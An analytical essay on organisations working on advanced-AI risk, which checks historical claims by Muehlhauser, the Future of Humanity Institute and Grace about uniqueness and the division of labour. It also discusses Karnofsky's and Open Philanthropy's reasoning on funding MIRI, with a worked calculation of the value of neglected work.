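The table lists organisations that worked on the risks of advanced AI or strategic questions about it. It leaves out funders, company teams and purely technical laboratories, and includes GovAI under the Oxford institute, which it belonged to until 2021. Some of the dates come from the EA Forum's wiki, whose entries *Future of Life Institute* and *AI Impacts* both give 2014.

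| End of | University centres | Other organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 3 |
| 2014 | Future of Humanity Institute, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | MIRI, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Foundational Research Institute, Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts | 7 |
| 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSET | MIRI, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Center on Long-Term Risk, Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI | 11 |

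Muehlhauser's claim of July 2012 holds up if it covers only organisations whose main purpose was to reduce the risk from advanced AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compared all kinds of threats, and the Cambridge centre had no postdoctoral researchers yet. The claim is weaker as a description of what the institutes had worked on. The Oxford institute had concentrated its research on AI risk for only nine months, though it planned to continue for at least another year. Muehlhauser also conceded that his own institute had spent most of its effort on building a movement, because it had lacked the money and the people for a serious research team.

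A slightly broader claim would have been false when Muehlhauser wrote it. Academics in "machine ethics" were already studying how to make machines behave well, and he called their field older, more prestigious and "vastly larger". Even the narrow claim had become doubtful by the end of 2014, for which the table lists seven organisations. Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, had helped to found two of the new ones. The institute therefore probably lost its special position partly because it had persuaded people that the subject mattered.

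In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute claimed to be unique and world-leading. It had been the only university centre in the table in 2011. By 2020 there were three others, and the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the long-term future, was in the same Oxford faculty. The Future of Humanity Institute was then unique only in its particular mix of subjects, which ranged from AI to alien life.

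The claim to be "world-leading" is easier to defend. The institute was well ahead of the Cambridge centre in Riedel and Deibel's citation counts and in the number of works Larks summarised in 2020. But both sources cover AI, while the institute claimed to lead on "big picture questions for human civilisation". Those could include much of climate science, demography and the study of nuclear war, and nobody has ranked the institute against organisations in all those fields.

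The same problem affects its 2011 claim. Sotala's comparison from that year supports the institute's lead over the Singularity Institute, but about two-thirds of the citations he counted for the institute were to a single article on cognitive enhancement. Its lead among the three organisations was therefore partly due to work on a subject it had already begun to leave.

Grace's March 2022 guess is about the division of labour, so checking it requires counting people. By "understanding the situation" she meant working out, for instance, how suddenly AI will advance and what exactly might destroy humanity. She treated technical safety research and AI governance as kinds of intervention. She admitted that she had not measured the ratio carefully.

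The field had about 400 full-time posts in 2022. If ten times as many people were intervening as were trying to understand the situation, about 36 of the 400 were trying to understand it. If the ratio was 100 to one, only about four were, and AI Impacts employed two of them. That leaves two people for Open Philanthropy, the Oxford institute and everybody else, which is hard to believe. The lower end of her range, ten to one, was plausible. Many governance researchers also try to work out what will happen, and if all of the roughly 100 governance posts counted as understanding, the ratio would be only three to one.

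By September 2025 the total had risen to about 1,100 posts. At a ratio of 100 to one, the whole field would have had about 11 people, but Epoch AI alone had about 25. The upper end of Grace's range was therefore too high by 2025, though ten to one was still possible.

It is harder to say who would have done the work otherwise. Grace began her surveys of AI researchers while she was in Oxford and might have continued them there if AI Impacts had never existed, so the surveys depended more on her than on either organisation.

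### Is being the only one a reason to give?

Karnofsky argued in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute that caring about a cause and believing that "Organization Y is the only one working on it" is not a good reason to support Organization Y. He argued that people tend to judge a project's prospects by comparing it with organisations they have heard of, which are mostly successful, and so expect too much of a new or weak group. He would have been extremely wary of an organisation that seemed incompetent even if he had fully accepted its mission and seen no other group pursuing it.

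He also argued that donors could support the cause without giving to this group, by putting money aside in a fund for it. One person could set up such a fund on behalf of many. Muehlhauser replied that in the United States the charity that administers such a fund does not have to spend the money as the donor wishes. He also thought it would probably be easier to reform his institute than to start another, because it already had donors, staff and experience with a cause that many people confuse with science fiction or "apocalyptic religion". He admitted that the institute also had a bad reputation in some places, which a new organisation would avoid.

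Muehlhauser also conceded that if somebody launched a more effective and equally flexible organisation, the Singularity Institute should probably close and try to move its donors and best people there.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI's early start some weight in 2016, for several reasons. MIRI had worked on the subject for many years "while few others were", so it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge its research. Paul Christiano, the technical adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which gave Open Philanthropy some reason to doubt its own low opinion. Open Philanthropy also expected traditional funders to give less to MIRI than to most other research it might support. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved something for having described the alignment problem so early.

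Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, took part in the 2016 decision. It was consistent with his 2012 view that being the only group is not enough to justify support. Open Philanthropy first had the research assessed, treated MIRI's early work as one consideration among several, and gave a third of the annual sum it had considered. It also warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

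The two arguments differ on what to conclude when nobody can judge an organisation's work. Open Philanthropy saw a chance that the work was better than it looked. Karnofsky had earlier criticised the Singularity Institute for making arguments too vague to assess. Work can be hard to judge because the subject is new or because the organisation explains itself badly, but only the first is a reason to judge the organisation generously.

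Rewarding past work may encourage other people to start on neglected subjects before there is any money in them, but past work does not show what the next donation will achieve.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose answering a certain question would be worth 1,000 units. The value of funding an organisation to answer it is then the importance of the question, multiplied by the organisation's chance of answering it (its competence) and by the chance that nobody else would do the work.

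| | Importance | Competence | Chance that nobody else would do it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak group working alone | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 18 |
| A strong group among many | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 60 |
| The weak group, if evaluators may have misjudged it | 1,000 | 5.6% | 90% | 50.4 |

The first two rows illustrate Karnofsky's point. The group working alone is worth less than a third as much as the strong one, although it is far harder to replace. The lone group's competence would have to reach about 6.7% for it to be worth as much as the strong one.

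The last row illustrates Open Philanthropy's doubt about its own judgement. The evaluators still think the group's competence is probably 2%, but they allow a one in five chance that they have misunderstood the work and the true figure is 20%. The average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, which nearly closes the gap. This doubt matters so much only because the evaluators could be wrong by a factor of ten and so few other people would do the work.

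The formula treats the three factors as independent, but often they are not. A group may be the only one working on a question because able people looked at it and decided they could not make progress. The formula also ignores timing. If other people would have done the same work five years later, the donor has only made it happen five years sooner.

Competence can also be negative. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute's research would probably have no effect, but that if it had any, it would increase the danger. With a competence of −2%, the first group in the table would be worth −18. Being the only such group would then count against it, because nobody else would have done the harm.

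The chance that nobody else would do the work can also fall as a field grows. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that few people or organisations worked on these risks full-time. The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes the movement's rise from niche to mainstream in the 2020s. If the chance that nobody else would do the work falls from 90% to 30%, the group working alone is worth 6 instead of 18, even though the group itself has not changed.

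It may not fall equally for every question. For example, Forethought now does most of the work on "ideal governance". If Forethought ran out of money, hundreds of new jobs in other parts of the field would not replace that work.
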